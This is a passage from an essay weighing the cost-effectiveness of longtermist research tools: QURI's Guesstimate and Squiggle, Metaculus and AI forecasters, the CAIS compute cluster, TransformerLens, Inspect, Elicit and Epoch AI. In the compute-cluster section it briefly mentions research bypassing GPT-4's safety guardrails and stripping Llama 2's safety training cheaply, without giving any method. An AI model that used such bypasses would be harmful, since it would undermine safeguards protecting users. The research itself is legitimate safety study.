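The most important objection came from a commenter who talked to many software engineers and wanted projects to suggest to them. The commenter saw few projects where engineering was the immediate obstacle, and thought projects generally fail for non-technical reasons, such as not solving an important problem. Gooen mostly agreed, but saw this as a difficulty in getting projects started. He replied that software startups face the same difficulty and have learned a lot about which people and teams can handle it. He wanted people who could do both the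 product work and the programming, and accepted that few people can do both and that those who can have other good options.

Gooen concedes a lot with that answer. A startup finds out fairly quickly that it has picked the wrong problem, because customers don't pay. But when people lose interest in a free tool, they just stop opening it, and a grant can keep the project going for years. The answer also replaces a shortage of researchers with a shortage of people who combine two rare skills, whereas Drayton had hoped that spending on tools would get around such shortages.

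Other commenters suggested asking organisations what they needed, or buying licences for commercial products such as Analytica, a modelling program. Gooen did not object to existing products, but worried that licences would stop small teams from seeing each other's work.

A year later James Brady made a related argument in Ought's *AI Safety Needs Great Product Builders* (2022). Ought was a nonprofit that developed Elicit, an AI assistant for reading research papers. Brady wrote that the field now had concrete ideas for building safer AI and needed teams to turn them into real systems and test them. Much of that is ordinary product development, so designers and product managers could contribute without a PhD. For example, Ought wanted AI systems to answer hard questions in small steps that a person could follow, which required working out how to display hundreds of steps on a screen.

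Brady's post is only partly an argument for force multipliers. Elicit helped other researchers, but it was also Ought's own experiment in AI safety. Brady described a constant trade-off between these aims, since too many popular features would slow the safety research, while too much research would produce something interesting that nobody used. A commenter added that product staff are useful only if a theory is worth scaling up, and that otherwise a researcher might do just as well with a little support. This seems right for tools generally. A field that is still unsure what to build should probably fund cheap prototypes before a product team.

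### Guesstimate, Squiggle and the tools that closed

The tools that followed cover most kinds of longtermist research. The table lists the main ones, who built them, and who maintains them.

| Tool | Purpose | Built by | Maintained by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesstimate and Squiggle | Calculating with uncertain numbers | Gooen and colleagues | Part-time contractors |
| Foretold and Metaforecast | Making and finding forecasts | Gooen and colleagues | Nobody |
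| Metaculus | Collecting and scoring forecasts | Metaculus | Metaculus |
| CAIS Compute Cluster | Free computing for AI safety experiments | Center for AI Safety | Center for AI Safety |
| TransformerLens | Studying the insides of language models | Neel Nanda | Other open-source developers |
| Elicit | Finding and summarising papers | Ought | A separate company |
| Epoch AI's datasets | Tracking progress in AI | Epoch AI | Epoch AI |

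Guesstimate is a spreadsheet whose cells can hold ranges instead of single numbers. Squiggle, a programming language for the same kind of calculation, is more powerful but takes longer to learn. Suppose a new tool will have 5 to 50 users, and each will gain 1–10% in output. The software draws thousands of random values from both ranges, multiplies them in pairs and shows the spread of the results. If both ranges are 90% intervals of lognormal distributions, which have a long upper tail, the tool adds an average of 0.8 researcher-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 0.1 to 2.5. Multiplying the two medians gives only 0.5, because it leaves out the small chance of a very large benefit.

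Gooen founded the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) in 2019 to develop such tools. QURI had received more than $850,000 by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute*. For 2025, Gooen planned a budget of about $262,000 to employ himself and one other engineer, and had raised $62,000 of it when he asked for donations in late 2024.

A reader then asked how many people used the tools and what they had achieved. Gooen had praised software for being measurable, but he could give only a partial account of its use. He said that use of Guesstimate was slowly declining, though it was still much more popular than Squiggle. A fair amount of Squiggle modelling happened on a public page where QURI couldn't measure activity well. Staff at several effective altruism organisations had used the tools, mostly for private models, and many organisations built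 a batch of models and then ignored them for months.

The FTX Future Fund used the tools for their largest project, an attempt to estimate the cost-effectiveness of its grants, but the work ended when FTX collapsed. No later user had been as ambitious. Gooen wrote that for an ordinary web application he would call these results "a minor success, but one with unsure cost-effectiveness". He was prouder of Squiggle as an experiment, because fewer than two full-time staff had produced a working language in under two years.

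His doubts seem justified if the benefit is saved time. In the worked example, a new researcher costs $1 million for five years of work, so QURI's budget for 2025 would buy about 1.3 years of research. Someone who spends two weeks a year on such models and now finishes in half the time gains about 2% in output. QURI would need about 64 such users to match the research its budget could buy.

Better decisions could be worth far more. If a model leads a funder to move a $5 million grant to something 10% better, the improvement is worth $500,000, or almost two years of QURI's budget. These gains come from a few users who control a lot of money, so losing the Future Fund may have mattered more than the slow decline in general use of Guesstimate.

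In June 2026 QURI stopped research and new software development. Gooen had accepted an AI safety job at Google DeepMind, which he judged to have higher expected value than continuing. One person's career choice is weak evidence about the value of tools in general, especially since he was also short of money for computing and worried that little time remained before very advanced AI. But he knew the difficulties and benefits of this kind of work better than almost anyone.

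Guesstimate and the Squiggle website will keep running, and QURI has enough money for at least four years of basic upkeep. Foretold and Metaforecast, a search engine for forecasts, had not worked for some time, and QURI is formally closing them. Gooen had used Foretold to show how predictable software costs can be. His cost figures may well have been right, but they didn't help predict whether enough people would want another forecasting platform.

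Maintaining a simple tool can be worthwhile even if building it was not. If upkeep costs $20,000 a year (an invented figure), about five of the occasional users described above would justify it. More complicated tools can't be maintained this cheaply. The team behind OpenRefine, a program for cleaning data, needs $140,000–160,000 a year for one general-purpose developer, and OpenRefine's *2026 Funding Update and Budget Direction* (2026) says the available funding is increasingly unlikely to cover this.

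QURI had few places to seek more funding. Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund, which had paid for platforms and tools, at the end of March 2026, though it still makes some forecasting grants through other funds. The Long-Term Future Fund, another of QURI's supporters, is also closing, but EA Funds says the fund's successor will support forecasting alongside its main work on AI.

Gooen had also tried to turn Guesstimate into a business, but found that the market was too narrow unless he changed the product a lot. Causal, a similar company that took venture capital, moved towards financial modelling and was then sold. As these cases show, Drayton's advice to look for needs distinctive to the field helps builders avoid competing with companies, but it also leads them towards tools that no customer will pay to maintain.

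### Metaculus and the people who read forecasts

Metaculus had much more money and many more users. Its users estimate the probability of future events, and the site combines their estimates and scores them once the answer is known. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave $2.75 million for the platform in April 2024, on top of an earlier $3 million, according to its *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)*. Open Philanthropy wrote that the earlier grant was meant to help people working on areas such as AI and biosecurity make better decisions. At the worked example's prices, the two grants together would pay for five or six additional researchers for five years each.

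Almost 3,000 participants, including some bots, entered the 2025 forecasting contest that Metaculus ran with the blog Astral Codex Ten (*Open Thread 419*). This number is a poor measure of adoption because it counts those who make forecasts, while the benefit to longtermist research comes from people who read the forecasts and then do something differently. *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting* describes a gap between forecasts that seem useful and forecasts that inform important decisions.

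In spring 2026 a former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, another prediction site, argued in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* that this gap had never closed. The post puts effective altruist spending on forecasting at nearly $100 million, and finds little evidence that it led to demonstrably better decisions. It compares forecasting to cryptocurrency because supporters of both start with a solution and look for problems to apply it to. The spending total is rough, and someone from the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, replied that the consultancy had never received the millions the post attributed to it. A commenter on *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* had earlier called Metaculus's publicly observable impact per dollar "underwhelming".

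The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs studies and tournaments, answered the 2026 critique in *Comment on "Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It"*. The reply lists effects on AI companies and government agencies, but many of the details are confidential. In the clearest public example, Coefficient Giving invited proposals for better AI benchmarks, partly because FRI's forecasters had expected AI systems to reach top scores on most existing ones within a few years. This benefit is plausible, but it came from a purpose-built tournament, so it provides little evidence about the value of a general platform.

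The Swift Centre's representative thought that funders had spent far too much on platforms and research and too little on helping institutions use forecasts, but would still spend hundreds of thousands of dollars to maintain Metaculus and similar platforms as a public good. This seems a sensible middle position. An existing forecast takes almost no effort to read, but more software won't replace the person in a supporting role who has to choose a question that bears on a real decision and explain the answer to the decision-maker.

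AI has since made the forecasts themselves much cheaper. In February 2026 Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems could overtake its community by April and its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) notes that hiring a team of top human forecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, and that public platforms cover only a small sample of questions. A researcher can now put almost any question to an AI forecaster. Metaculus has released its own, Autocast, which its director of product demonstrated to Hanania in *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*.

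These changes probably make Metaculus's crowd less valuable but its questions more valuable. Its FutureEval benchmark now scores AI models on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Models can't memorise the answers, so the questions are a better test than most fixed benchmarks. Metaculus also offers $175,000 a year in prizes to developers of forecasting bots as part of FutureEval.

The most useful questions for longtermist strategy are conditional, such as how much a particular safeguard would reduce the risk of an engineered pandemic. FRI tested AI forecasters on conditional questions about a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Newer systems are presumably better at conditional questions, but a win in the Metaculus Cup doesn't show how much better.

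### Shared computing and code for experiments

Shared tools have a better record in experimental AI safety, where different teams can run the same code on the same models. CAIS, the nonprofit behind the QARY models, lends researchers computing power that many could not afford. CAIS's *Compute Cluster* describes a cluster of 256 A100 chips, which are built for training AI models, and a team that supports its users.

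The cluster supported 77 AI safety papers in 2024, according to CAIS, though they can't all have depended on it equally. Work done on the cluster over the years includes a method for bypassing the safety guardrails on GPT-4 and other models, a large study of the trustworthiness of GPT models that won an award at NeurIPS, and a demonstration that most of the safety training can be removed from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Researchers could surely have found that much money elsewhere, though the experiments that led to the final result may have cost more. Another paper, on detecting malicious Android apps, has a much weaker connection to the long-run future.

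CAIS doesn't give the cost of the cluster, but at an assumed rental price of $1.50 per chip per hour, 256 chips would cost about $3.4 million for a full year, or $44,000 for each of the 77 papers. If the cluster made only one in five of the papers possible, each additional paper cost about $220,000 in computing. If it made half of them possible, the figure is below $90,000. The higher figure is slightly more than the cost of a year of a new researcher's work in the worked example, and neither figure includes the salaries of the people who wrote the papers.

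CAIS is one of the few builders to state a counterfactual. On its application form, it hopes that the cluster will enable research "which would otherwise be infeasible". CAIS adds that the cluster is mainly for professors because capacity is limited. The cluster therefore complements training, since professors supervise PhD students who need to run experiments. But access has not been reliable. At one time CAIS accepted no applications, and at another it accepted new outside users only if they had AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. This makes it risky for a researcher to plan a two-year project around free computing.

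TransformerLens is a free code library first written by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, and now maintained by other developers. It lets researchers record the numbers a language model computes internally and change them while the model is running. For example, they can switch off one component and see whether the model still answers a question correctly. Without such a library, each team would have to write and check its own code before starting an experiment.

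ARENA uses TransformerLens to teach interpretability, so the library makes training researchers cheaper, and the course brings the library new users. Funders would be misled if they tried to credit an ARENA graduate's first paper to just one of the two. The library needs regular work because someone has to add support for each new model design. If the maintainers stopped for a year, it would still work on older models, but researchers studying current ones would need another tool.

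Inspect does a similar job for evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute released it as open-source software in 2024, with a common format for setting tasks and recording what a model did. This lets one group run another's test on a new model without rewriting the test. A government employs many of Inspect's developers, so a longtermist funder can pay for missing tests, which are usually the harder part, rather than the general framework.

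Like the cell lines that biologists obtain from resource centres, these libraries save users from each having to produce the same thing. They also carry a similar risk, since an error in shared code could affect dozens of papers, as contaminated cells did.

### Tools for reading and argument

Much longtermist work involves no experiments. Macrostrategy, for example, studies how large developments such as advanced AI could shape the long-run future, and which of them deserve attention first. Its researchers mostly read, argue and make judgements about questions that no test could settle. They can share sources and arguments, but may still disagree about what matters even when they agree on all the facts.

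Literature tools help researchers find and summarise papers. TERRA, a bibliography from the University of Cambridge, looks for papers on existential risk using a program trained on people's judgements about which papers dealt with the subject. Elicit was more ambitious, and in 2022 its developers tried to summarise several papers in one or two sentences, but the largest language model they could use invented facts and attributed findings to the wrong papers. They got around this partly by splitting the task into smaller steps.

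General-purpose AI can now do much of what these tools were built to do. The Claude agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study, for example, were good at searching the literature. Elicit became a separate company in 2023, which suits a product that any scientist might want. Longtermist money helped start it, but other companies were likely to build something similar, so the money probably got it started earlier and put some attention on showing users how it reached an answer. TERRA covered a narrower subject, existential risk, but a general assistant can look for those papers too.

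Original data are harder to replace. Epoch AI records how much computing power companies use to train their models, how well the models perform and how quickly both are growing. Anyone arguing about when advanced AI will arrive needs these figures, and would take months to collect them alone. McAleese counts 25 FTEs at Epoch. At $150,000 each, their salaries would come to $3.75 million a year, enough for almost 19 researcher-years in the worked example. If Epoch's data raised each user's output by 5%, it would need about 375 users to match that, roughly as many people as McAleese lists under non-technical "governance" and "research" combined.

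Epoch could plausibly reach that number, because journalists, economists and governments use its figures too. The calculation also assumes that its staff only build infrastructure, when many of them publish their own analysis. But a 5% gain is a guess. FRI's chief executive compares Epoch with Our World in Data, a website that publishes global statistics, and thinks the benefits of such work are too widely spread to measure easily.

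Gooen's software has helped with arguments that depend on a number. When the Centre for Effective Altruism published a Squiggle model of how much it costs an organisation when someone leaves, readers who disagreed could change an input and see whether the conclusion still held. This is better than arguing about the conclusion directly, but it doesn't help when people disagree about what the model should include. Gooen also ran several workshops and concluded that getting most effective altruism organisations to write many more models would take far more training, so even this tool depended on teaching people to use it. He now expects AI to write most such models.

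The simplest tools, public forums where researchers post arguments and other people object, may have helped conceptual researchers most. Gooen counted LessWrong among the field's internal tools. On a forum, a researcher can get a serious objection within a day, before spending months on a flawed idea, and everyone else can read the exchange. The best objection to Gooen's case appeared in the comments below it. Nobody seems to have measured the forums' effect on research, and they probably also waste a good deal of time.

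These tools can supply a fact, a probability or an objection, but none can reliably choose the question or decide how much weight an argument deserves. For a macrostrategy researcher who spends most of the week on those judgements, f in the multiplier formula is small, and another good colleague to argue with could easily be worth more than a faster search engine.

### Missing failures and shared credit

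Successful tools are easy to find because people still use them. Foretold's failure is on record mainly because Gooen wrote about it, and many other projects must have disappeared without an announcement. QURI's closing notice is a rare record of one builder's failures as well as its successes. It lists five applications, two of which had stopped working. At that failure rate, the tool in the worked example would need a field of 55 people to break even, instead of 33. Five applications is a tiny sample, and the true failure rate is probably higher, since QURI raised money for seven years and most hobby projects never raise any.

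Several projects can also take credit for the same research. The papers that CAIS supported include one by Nanda and four other interpretability researchers. If they also used TransformerLens, the paper could count toward the output of the cluster, the library and whoever paid the researchers' salaries. If a paper requires a researcher, a library and a computer, it wouldn't exist if any one of them were missing, so it can be accurate to credit the whole paper to each. Adding up these credits would count the same paper more than once, so a funder can't compare tools and training by dividing each one's budget by the number of papers it supported.

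A better method is to find out what happens when one input is missing. CAIS could ask professors who wanted to use the cluster while applications were closed what they did instead. Some will have rented chips or switched to a smaller model, so their papers didn't depend on the cluster. Others will have dropped their projects, and only those dropped projects show what the cluster adds.
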